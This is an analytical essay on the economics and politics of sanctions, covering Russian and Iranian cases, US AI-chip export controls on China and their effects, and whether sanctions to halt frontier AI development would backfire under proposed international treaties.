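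Other studies suggest that firms can't count on this protection. Nivorozhkin (2026), in *Sectoral Adaptation and Strategic Resilience*, followed publicly listed Russian companies from 2014 to 2021 and found that neither state ownership nor strategic status consistently protected them. Energy companies did badly throughout. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, found that after 2022, firms that had relied on newly restricted imports, including firms in the military supply chain, lost 14 per cent of their output and sold less to the government.

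Nigmatulina co-wrote that paper with three others, so one researcher's outlook probably doesn't explain the change. A more likely reason is that the earlier sanctions mainly cut firms off from foreign loans. A state with money can replace those loans, but it can't replace a component that nobody in the country makes.

### Losses at the top in Iran

Firms owned by Iran's political elite had more to gain from a settlement than unconnected firms. In *On Target?*, Draca, Garred and colleagues (2022) studied how share prices on the Iranian stock exchange responded to news of progress in the talks on lifting sanctions. Shares in unconnected firms rose, but the response was especially sharp for firms belonging to two political bodies with substantial influence over the nuclear programme.

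If investors were right, the sanctions had been costing the elite a lot of money, so its members had a strong reason to want a deal. Draca and colleagues also call the sanctions "blunt" because they hurt many firms with no connection to the nuclear programme.

However, share prices miss some of what the elite earned. A body that owns a listed cement company may also profit from smuggling, and a deal would reduce that income without affecting the cement company's shares. A reason to negotiate also does not explain why Iran eventually reached an agreement in 2015, when many other things were at stake. But the study is good evidence that insiders do not always profit from sanctions.

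### How a pump maker becomes an opponent of peace

Import substitution can create a group that gains from sanctions and did not exist when the dispute began. Suppose a repair shop owner has no opinion about the policy that led to the sanctions. Once foreign pumps disappear, he spends 600,000 on a plant that can make 10,000 pumps a year. He makes them for 130 each, sells them for just under 150, and earns almost 200,000 a year.

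If the government settles the dispute after two years and foreign pumps return at 100, the pump maker has to close with about 200,000 of his investment unrecovered, so he has a strong reason to oppose a settlement. His customers have a larger combined interest in one, because without it they pay nearly 500,000 a year more for pumps. But if there are 5,000 of them, each loses only about 100 a year, which is hardly worth a trip to the capital to lobby, while the pump maker has enough at stake to go.

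Learning to make pumps more cheaply would not necessarily change his mind. If his costs fall to 95, he can survive competition at 100, but a settlement would still cut his profit on each pump from about 55 to 5. He would have to sell about eleven times as many pumps to earn the same amount, and he could do that only if the settlement also opened large markets abroad.

But the pump maker cares about the price of pumps, not the disputed policy. A government that wants to settle can leave him just as well off by promising a tariff of 50 per pump. He will oppose the settlement only if it requires open trade or he doesn't believe the promise. He might even support a partial settlement that let him buy foreign motors and seals more cheaply while keeping out finished foreign pumps.

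Real cases document parts of this account. After Napoleon's defeat, France kept its tariffs on British cotton goods, as its new mill owners would have wanted, but the owners had not been able to prevent the peace. Russia has kept renewing its 2014 ban on Western food imports, which suits its pig and poultry farmers. But the government also wants to retaliate for as long as Western sanctions last, so the renewals don't show that farmers caused them.

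Leaders who profit from sanctions can still make concessions. According to Peksen, the sanctions on Serbia encouraged President Slobodan Milosevic and his associates to take part in smuggling. They had as much reason as anyone to want the sanctions to continue, but Milosevic accepted the Dayton Accords.

There is good evidence that sanctions create winners and that governments sometimes keep protecting them afterwards. None of these cases establishes that the winners then make a government refuse a settlement it would otherwise have accepted, which is an inference from their interests. The inference is even weaker for new producers in Russia after 2022. Egorov and colleagues found that competitors and newcomers did not make up for the output lost by firms that depended on sanctioned imports, which suggests that relatively few new producers have appeared.

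### Repression and leaders' survival

A government that can't pay enough people to support it may repress the rest. Peksen reports robust evidence that sanctions lead to more repression, including killings, torture and political imprisonment, especially in less democratic states. Hardship and foreign support for the opposition can encourage protests, and a government that has kept its police and soldiers loyal is likely to respond with force. Even without protests, leaders can use sanctions as an excuse to treat rivals as agents of a hostile power.

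Senders often impose sanctions because a government has become more repressive, so it is hard to establish whether sanctions themselves increase repression. Peksen notes that in Venezuela, daily protests and clashes came before the American sanctions. In principle, sanctions could also leave a government unable to afford repression, but Peksen argues that they seldom do enough damage for that.

But Nikolay Marinov's *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (2005) found that economic pressure made leaders more likely to lose office. It compared countries under such pressure with others over the second half of the twentieth century. Gold and colleagues mention it as one of the few quantitative studies of the political effects of sanctions.

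Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010) that the effect of sanctions on a ruler's hold on power depends on the kind of autocracy. Sanctions made personalist rulers, who govern through their own network of followers instead of a party or the army, more likely to lose power, including through coups. They had little effect on leaders of single-party and military regimes. Escribà-Folch and Wright explain that personalist rulers depend more on outside income to pay their followers, whereas single-party and military regimes can raise taxes and shift spending towards rewards and repression. President Banda of Malawi, who could not replace his foreign backers, fits this pattern.

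Putin fits the finding less well, although scholars often describe his rule as personalist. One reason may be that Russia has kept selling oil and gas, so he still has money to pay his followers. The finding is also an average across many countries, so one ruler who stays in power doesn't contradict it.

A leader's fall doesn't guarantee a concession. Israel's settlement policy changed in 1992 because Shamir lost to an opponent who disagreed with him. But if a coup removed Putin, his successor might well be another member of the same elite, and would face a public that strongly approved of taking Crimea.

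## What have chip export controls changed in China?

The American controls on advanced chips are meant to deny China a capability, and since 2018 they have pushed Chinese companies towards Chinese suppliers. But China's leading AI companies still want American hardware, and they have bought it, rented it abroad and probably smuggled it. The effect of the controls is harder to measure because Beijing now turns away some chips that Washington would let Chinese companies buy.

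### Eight years of rules and reversals

China had decided to make more of its own chips well before Washington restricted their sale. In 2014 the government set up a national fund to invest in semiconductors. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for Chinese producers to supply 40 per cent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. In chips, China fell far short of the 2020 target, partly because Chinese companies could still import better ones.

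Washington first targeted individual companies by adding them to the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. American firms need a licence to sell specified goods to anyone on the list. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the main Chinese cases. In October 2018 BIS listed the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua. Two days later American prosecutors charged the company with stealing trade secrets, but an American judge acquitted it in 2024. In May 2019 BIS listed Huawei, the telecommunications company, for breaking sanctions on Iran. It later listed SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, over its military links, and said it would refuse by default to license equipment needed only to make chips at 10 nm or below.

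In October 2022 the United States widened its controls from named companies to whole classes of chips and chip-making tools. Since then it has several times changed which processors Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, may sell to China.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bars Nvidia's best AI chips, and Nvidia designs weaker ones for China |
| October 2023 | The United States bars the weaker ones too, and Nvidia designs the still weaker H20 |
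| April 2025 | The United States requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales |
| July 2025 | The United States agrees to allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider H200 licences case by case |
| August 2026 | China approves the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent |
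| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China, and BIS restricts the renting of advanced chips abroad |

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the January 2026 rule. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

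These reversals both discourage and encourage Chinese investment. A chip designer who fears Nvidia's return may hesitate to expand, like the pump maker who expects foreign pumps back in two years. But customers have learned that a chip they can buy in March may be unavailable in April, and they may pay extra for a supplier that Washington can't cut off.

### Who replaced the American suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues matched BIS's lists with a database of which companies supply which others, up to late 2023. They compared listed Chinese firms with unlisted Chinese firms that also bought from American suppliers, from three years before listing to three years after. They estimated that listed firms formed 60 per cent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than they otherwise would have (β = 0.470, and e^0.470 − 1 ≈ 0.60).

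| Outcome for listed Chinese firms | β | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships ended with American suppliers | 0.567 | Up 76% |
| New relationships with Chinese suppliers | 0.470 | Up 60% |
| Chinese share of all suppliers | 0.302 | Up 35% |
| American share of all suppliers | −0.327 | Down 28% |
| Total number of suppliers | 0.064 | No measurable change |

With stricter statistical controls, the 60 per cent figure falls to 49, but the pattern is the same. Before they were listed, the listed firms had not been moving away from American suppliers any faster than other firms, which makes it more likely that the listings caused the change.

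They also bought more from America's allies. Companies in places such as Japan, Taiwan and the European Union that already supplied a listed firm increased their revenue by 14 to 17 per cent relative to similar companies. Large Chinese firms bought lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML for years until the Dutch government restricted the sales. So the controls led to both import substitution and import diversion.

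A count of suppliers doesn't measure their quality. A firm that replaces one excellent American component with three mediocre Chinese ones gains three Chinese suppliers but may have a worse product. The database also relies on company filings, websites, press releases and news reports, and a listed firm has good reason to publicise its Chinese suppliers and keep quiet about its American ones. Many of the listed firms are in telecommunications or transport, so the results describe technology controls in general.

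The study may also understate the effect, because American suppliers pulled back from Chinese firms that were not on any list. After BIS listed one of its customers, an American supplier ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with other Chinese customers, perhaps fearing that they would pass goods on to listed firms or be listed next. It also formed fewer new relationships. Crosignani and colleagues put that fall at 60 to 68 per cent, but their coefficients of −0.472 and −0.523 imply only about 40 per cent, and they seem to have dropped the minus sign when converting them. Even with the smaller fall, unlisted Chinese firms had reason to look for suppliers at home, and comparing them with listed firms misses that.

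The American suppliers lost an average of 2.5 per cent of their market value within 20 trading days of a listing, or $130 billion in total, and had not found replacement customers three years later. They cut jobs but not investment, so there is little sign yet that the controls have weakened the American lead they were meant to protect.

### Did listed firms become more inventive?

Economists have reached opposite answers to this question. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024) found in the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* that listed firms produced fewer and lower-quality patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. It was smaller for firms that already had many patents and for those in industries closer to the American level. Listing seems to have reduced these firms' access to skilled people as well as to parts. Before the blockade,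 French cotton spinners had found skilled people harder to obtain than parts.

In *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, Yu, Wang and Zhang studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2010 to 2017. They also found that export controls reduced innovation in the short term, partly by lowering the quality of imported goods. The effect was strongest for state-owned firms and heavy importers.

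Other studies found gains among firms on the US Entity List. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports that listed firms applied for more patents and spent more on research between 2017 and 2022, mainly where competition was intense and costs were high. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised manufacturers' research intensity by 16.58 per cent the following year, partly because of government subsidies. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending or research intensity.

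Some of the disagreement may come from how research effort is measured. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it rises if revenue falls and spending stays the same. A firm that spends 10 on research out of revenue of 100 has an intensity of 10 per cent. If listing cuts its revenue to 86 and it still spends 10, its intensity rises to 11.6 per cent, an increase of about 16 per cent with no extra research spending.

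Spending can also rise while results get worse, because engineers have to redesign products around the parts they can still buy. This would explain why some studies found more spending and others found weaker patents, but not why two studies disagree about spending. The evidence that buyers shifted to Chinese suppliers is stronger than the evidence that Chinese invention surged.

### Bought, rented and smuggled

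Strong Chinese AI models are poor evidence of import substitution, because a company can train them without Chinese chips. Suppose a company gets 25% of its computing power from Chinese chips, 15% from Nvidia chips it stockpiled before a ban, 10% from smuggled chips and 50% from a data centre it rents in Malaysia. Only the Chinese chips count as import substitution. If the rental stops, the company loses half its computing power at once, and the stockpile becomes less useful each year as newer chips appear elsewhere.

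Renting grew because the rules did not clearly forbid it. In October 2023 BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing power was not subject to the export rules.

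The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 H200 chips at roughly 15,800 units each. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns if it later begins renting them to Chinese companies on that scale.

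Renting seems to have been far bigger than the licensed trade. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects to lose no revenue, because other buyers are waiting for its chips. Its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, an annual rate of just under $10 billion. The Jefferies forecast is uncertain and may include customers in South-East Asia who have nothing to do with China, but even half its lower figure would be more than twice the licensed trade.

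The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China". A company with enough good domestic chips would have less reason to complain.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose internal values are public. These suggest the models were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Even if the study is right, it identifies only the type of chip, not whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad, for example in Malaysia.

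### How far Chinese chips have come

China's position varies between the stages of making an AI chip, and it is strongest in design.

| Stage | What Chinese firms can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon design AI processors | Designs have to suit what Chinese plants can make |
| Fabrication | SMIC makes 7 nm chips | Its older machines make the process slow and wasteful |
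| Memory | Chinese firms make ordinary memory chips in large numbers | South Korean firms lead in the stacked memory that AI chips need, and the United States restricted its sale to China in 2024 |
| Tools | Chinese firms sell machines for etching and coating silicon | Only ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, and it has never delivered one to China |
| Software | Huawei offers its own programming tools | Most AI developers are used to Nvidia's |

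Controls on finished chips give Chinese designers more customers, but controls on tools and memory make those customers harder to serve. The controls on tools have held SMIC back without stopping its progress. SMIC's export-control listing was meant to keep it from making chips at 10 nm or below, yet by 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made. SMIC is still at least two generations behind the best Taiwanese plants.

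Reliable production figures are scarce. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had reason to make the controls look effective, and output has probably grown since. But the figure is still useful to compare with the 600,000 H200 chips that, according to Reuters, were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026.

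James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that home-made chips have cornered the Chinese market. This does not by itself show that China is making more chips, because their market share can rise without any increase in production. Suppose Chinese companies want to buy 100 chips, 40 of them Chinese and 60 American. If either government blocks 50 of the American chips, the Chinese share rises from 40 per cent to 80 per cent (40 out of 50), though Chinese plants have made no more chips. Market share also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

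### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

The United States began to allow sales of the H200, a better chip than China's own. Chinese companies could then have shown whether they still preferred the domestic product, but Beijing did not let them choose freely.

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. James reports that each could buy up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains that Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed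 more computing power.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries.

The chips in Hong Kong are evidence that buyers expected to use them, so Chinese chips had probably not matched the H200 by late 2026. They also show that Beijing's import policy, as well as the American controls, was keeping Nvidia out. Some of the sales that Chinese chipmakers won in 2026 came from that policy, much as some of Russian cheesemakers' sales came from Moscow's food ban.

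### Would it have happened anyway?

The argument that the controls sped up substitution depends on how customers responded. China's plans already supplied money, but a Chinese internet company had little reason to accept a worse chip and unfamiliar software while it could still buy from Nvidia. The controls took that option away from many buyers, and listed firms moved to Chinese suppliers only after they were listed. Xi Jinping also blamed foreign pressure. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) quotes him saying in 2018 that rising protectionism was "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach". But he had wanted self-reliance since 2015, so he had reason to blame foreign pressure whether or not it caused the change.

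There is also a good case that China would have done much of this anyway. The national fund and the 2025 plan came years before the controls. The AI boom that began in late 2022 made almost any AI chip valuable, even second-rate ones. And the government has left 600,000 good chips in a warehouse, so it clearly has reasons for making its own besides being unable to buy them.

But Beijing may be refusing the chips because it learned from earlier bans not to rely on them, which would fit Clayton and colleagues' theory. Studies of individual firms can't settle the matter, because every Chinese firm faced the same national plans, boom and fear of being cut off. Most likely, the controls did little to change China's goal but brought its chipmakers customers sooner.

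Lau's complaint and the scale of renting suggest that the controls have so far reduced Chinese companies' supply of advanced computing. The controls could still backfire if they lead Chinese plants to supply plenty of good chips years earlier than they otherwise would have, because Washington would then lose much of its lead and its means of pressure. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument when he lobbied to sell the H200, though he also stood to gain from the sales.

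### What Chinese people want in response

Three research teams have studied how Chinese people react to American economic pressure. Their main findings are about policies and behaviour, so they don't show whether the controls made the government more popular.

Steinberg and Tan, political scientists at American universities, ran three online experiments with about 3,000 people each, recruited through a Chinese crowdsourcing service. The participants were younger and better educated than the average Chinese citizen. They rated whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). Some first read a reminder that the United States had raised its own barriers.

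| Survey | Average rating without a reminder | Effect of the reminder | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | About −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July–August 2019 | About 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

Support for openness fell between the first two surveys even among people who saw no reminder, and this fall was about three times as large as the effect of the reminder. In May 2019, between those surveys, the United States raised its tariffs and added Huawei to its Entity List. The fall could have had other causes, but differences in the participants' age, income or education don't explain it. In 2021, support was still about two points lower than in April 2019.

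In a second experiment in the 2019 surveys, people who read about American restrictions on high-tech products became much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. In the trade experiments, a wish to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the change in opinion, so most of it seems to have been a turn against trade in general. That would make it easier for Beijing to justify keeping out chips from any foreign country.

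*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025) reports a randomised online experiment with Chinese internet users. Reminding them of competition with the United States over AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, made them more willing to share personal data with private companies. Men and university graduates reacted most strongly, which the researchers attribute to nationalism. The reminders also made people more likely to see data as important to Chinese companies' success in AI. This is a small example of mobilisation that might help the industry directly, although people may not share as much data as they say they would.

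*Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports the most recent survey, which asked about the chip controls themselves. The Carter Center, an American non-profit organisation, and Emory University surveyed 2,506 adults between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. They used a Chinese survey company's panel, with quotas to match the population by age, sex and region. Asked how China should respond to continued restrictions on chips, 40 per cent chose limiting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Another 35 per cent chose investing more in China's own chip industry, 21 per cent chose getting around the restrictions through third countries, and 4 per cent chose negotiating with the United States.

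More people wanted to retaliate than to build substitutes, and only 4 per cent put talks first. Yet 57 per cent expected China and the United States to reach a balanced trade deal, so the low support for talks may reflect pessimism about talks on chips, or a belief that China should retaliate before it negotiates. The survey has no comparison group and no round from before the controls, so it doesn't show that the controls caused these views. Trump also announced the H200 sales while the survey was under way, so some people were answering about restrictions he had just said he would relax.

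## Would pressure to stop frontier AI development backfire?

No government has used sanctions to make another stop developing frontier AI, the most capable current general AI systems, which take very large amounts of advanced computing hardware to train. The American chip controls aim instead to keep China behind while American companies continue development. Any answer is therefore an inference from sanctions over other disputes, and depends on how closely the AI case resembles those disputes.

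### What people have proposed

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a worldwide limit on training, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed text since comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction.

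*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need its approval. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. These limits would apply equally to all members, including the United States and China. Members would also restrict research into more efficient ways of training AI.

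From the start, coalition members would by default block exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines to states outside the coalition. If credible evidence emerged that any state, member or not, was working towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or use military force to destroy them. A government that took such action would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for all this does not exist yet.

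*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects a voluntary halt, arguing that armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger a pause and that each side would suspect the other of working in secret. It expects deterrence to be more effective. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would know that its rivals could sabotage its data centres, a situation the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper also proposes denying advanced chips to terrorists and small pariah states. Sanctions matter more in the MIRI draft, where they are the main step between persuasion and force.

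### Where the two governments stand

By late November 2026 the United States and China were holding talks about AI, but neither was asking for a halt. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which China's foreign ministry confirmed, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

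The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. None of these agreements limits how capable a system either country may train. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the governments are discussing the systems MIRI fears.

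Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks these modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow for now. He points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

Beijing's response to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, is the best available clue to how it would receive a demand to stop. In September he called on companies to slow the pace of improvements in AI capabilities. A foreign ministry spokesman answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had also argued for tighter chip controls on China. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called his proposal a "Cold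 War playbook", as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports.

Beijing was responding to one company's chief executive and might treat a government's offer differently. But the executive had combined a call for restraint with a plan to keep China behind, and the Chinese press focused on the plan. The United States is the country best placed to impose sanctions in favour of a halt, but for now Trump does not want one either. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in the same week he dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and said the United States must beat China.

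### What a target would weigh

Under the rule D > V + pR, a target gives way when holding out would hurt it more (D) than losing the policy (V) and being weaker in later disputes (pR). A government's beliefs about AI affect both V and R. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country's economic power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has. They also suggest that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. A government that believed this would value its own AI programme highly, which raises V. It would also expect to be at a rival's mercy if it stopped and the rival did not, which raises R.

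In the earlier example, a rival with V of 4, R of 10 and p of 0.7 lost 11 by conceding, so sanctions that made it lose 12 would have worked. Suppose its belief about AI doubles V to 8 and R to 20. It would now lose 8 + 0.7 × 20 = 22 by conceding, so the same sanctions would be much too weak.

If the sender accepts the same limit, the target no longer has to fear that the sender will race ahead. The target would still lose some reputation by conceding, so let R fall to 5. It then loses 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 11.5 by conceding, and sanctions worth 12 are just enough. V might also fall, since one reason to have a frontier programme is to keep up with the other side's.

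This works only if the target believes the sender has stopped. If it thinks there is an even chance that the sender is cheating, R is 12.5, halfway between 5 and 20, and the target loses 16.75 by conceding. Letting the target inspect the sender's data centres could therefore achieve as much as a large increase in sanctions. The American government would have to accept Chinese inspectors in return for Chinese restraint. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would also give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information.

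Beliefs could also push V the other way. A government that came to think superintelligence might kill its own citizens would have a reason to stop even without pressure. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this, since they expect other countries to sign once they understand the danger. If they are right, sanctions would be needed only for a few holdouts. Otherwise, the coalition would be trying to coerce governments that see the demand as a trick.

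### Nine conditions

The table applies the evidence from other sanctions to a demand to stop frontier AI. "Strong" means several kinds of evidence agree. "Mixed" means studies disagree or cannot separate the condition from other causes. "Argued only" means the case rests on theory.

| Condition | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The target expects more conflict with the sender | Refusal, and early stockpiling or building | Mixed: hostile targets concede less often, but they may also have less trade to lose |
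| Other suppliers will sell to the target | Failure, usually without backfire | Mixed: clear in case histories, weak in cross-national averages |
| The target already has plants and skilled people | Faster home production | Mixed: it helped Rhodesia, but Russia's results after 2022 fit no simple pattern |
| Production needs inputs that few countries make | Slow or poor substitution | Strong: Rhodesian cars, Russian airliners and Chinese AI chips all fit |
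| The coalition is broad | More concessions on major demands | Mixed: the raw gap is large, but it partly reflects the period |
| The demand is clear and the target can meet it | More concessions | Argued only: some data favour small demands, but they do not measure clarity |
| The sender accepts the same limit | A lower cost of conceding | Argued only |
| National prestige is at stake | Refusal and anger at the sender | Mixed: opinion studies fit, but few link opinion to a government's decision |
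| The government controls the media | Easier blame shifting, perhaps a rally | Mixed: Israelis reacted strongly to a mild measure despite a free press |

Only the entry on inputs has strong support. It implies that pressure would slow a target that refuses to comply, but it is little help in predicting whether the target would concede. The conditions that would matter most for a shared halt have the weakest support, because researchers have studied hardly any sanctions meant to make a target accept a limit that the sender had also accepted.

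### If China is the target

If the United States and its allies demanded that China stop training frontier models while American companies continued, China would have many reasons to refuse. Its government expects the rivalry over technology to continue, treats AI as a source of national strength and controls the press that would explain the dispute to the public. It has also supported the country's chip industry through a decade of industrial policy. Companies that have gained customers because of the American controls would also have reason to oppose a deal, particularly one that both limited large training runs and let Nvidia back into the Chinese market.

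Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, but Trump has two years left in office, so Chinese officials would have to guess what several later American presidents might demand. Trump's warm relations with Xi therefore offer limited reassurance about future conflict. He told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

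China can also hurt the sender more than Russia did with its food ban, which did only mild harm. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Beijing had already threatened countermeasures over the latest American chip rule. A demand to halt AI development altogether would presumably provoke a stronger response, and some members of the coalition might decide that the demand was not worth the harm to them.

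China would most likely refuse and put still more money into its own chips. It would probably have less computing power for some years, because its plants still lack the tools and memory to replace Nvidia's chips. The pressure could therefore slow China at first and backfire later.

The MIRI draft avoids this case by making China one of the states imposing sanctions. Scher and colleagues write that the coalition must accommodate the strategic interests of both the United States and China. Their sanctions would mainly target other states, whose position is quite different from China's.

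### If the target imports or rents its computing

A country might have a national AI programme, a few thousand imported chips and a long contract with a foreign data centre, but no chip plants. The data centre's owner can end its access in a day. Scher and colleagues think AI chips are useful for only a few years, so a stockpile would not make the country independent for long. To make its own chips, it would need machines that only one or two companies sell, and those companies are in countries likely to join the coalition.

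Sanctions would badly hurt such a country, and it could do little to replace what it lost. It would also have less to fear from looking weak, unless it saw the coalition's leaders as enemies. Under the rule, many governments in this position should concede, some at the first threat. Sanctions are very unlikely to backfire here by spurring home production, at least of the chips.

The main danger is import diversion. If China stayed outside the coalition, it could sell its own chips or rent out computing power, much as it has kept Russia supplied. China is short of advanced chips, so it could not replace Nvidia for everyone, but it could help a few favoured states. If China joined, the biggest alternative supplier would disappear. I doubt a coalition could count on that benefit, since smugglers would remain, but it is the best reason in the sanctions evidence for building one around the United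 States and China.

American policy already puts some pressure on countries like this. The November rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Malaysian data-centre company may therefore need a licence when an American competitor nearby does not. Malaysia's government has no dispute with Washington over superintelligence, but it has a new reason to want a supplier that Washington can't control. This is the incentive Clayton and colleagues describe. It is too early to know whether anyone will act on it.

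A few states would refuse to stop under any pressure. Scher and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. An isolated government that thinks a technology will keep it in power may accept almost any hardship to get it.

### How good is the comparison?

Hardware is the feature of AI that most favours pressure, because so few companies make the most advanced parts. ASML is the only maker of the best lithography machines. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the production of stacked memory. Most embargoes have covered goods with many more makers, such as oil, food and farm pumps.

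Knowledge is much harder to withhold than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take 10²² in a little over four years, and its training would no longer need the coalition's approval. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. But a coalition can't stop a published idea at a border, and engineers who are short of chips have more reason to look for ways to use fewer. Denying chips could therefore speed up the progress that makes chips matter less. This kind of backfire would be peculiar to AI, though nobody has shown that it happens.

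A sender would also struggle to tell whether a target had complied. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but are unsure about one with 1,000. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so 1,000 could do it in about 12 days. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford.

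Sanctions can continue even after the target has complied. Iraq had given up its banned weapons, but its enemies did not believe it. A state that stopped its AI programme might likewise remain under sanctions because it couldn't prove that it had no hidden data centre. Other governments would then see that stopping had brought no relief.

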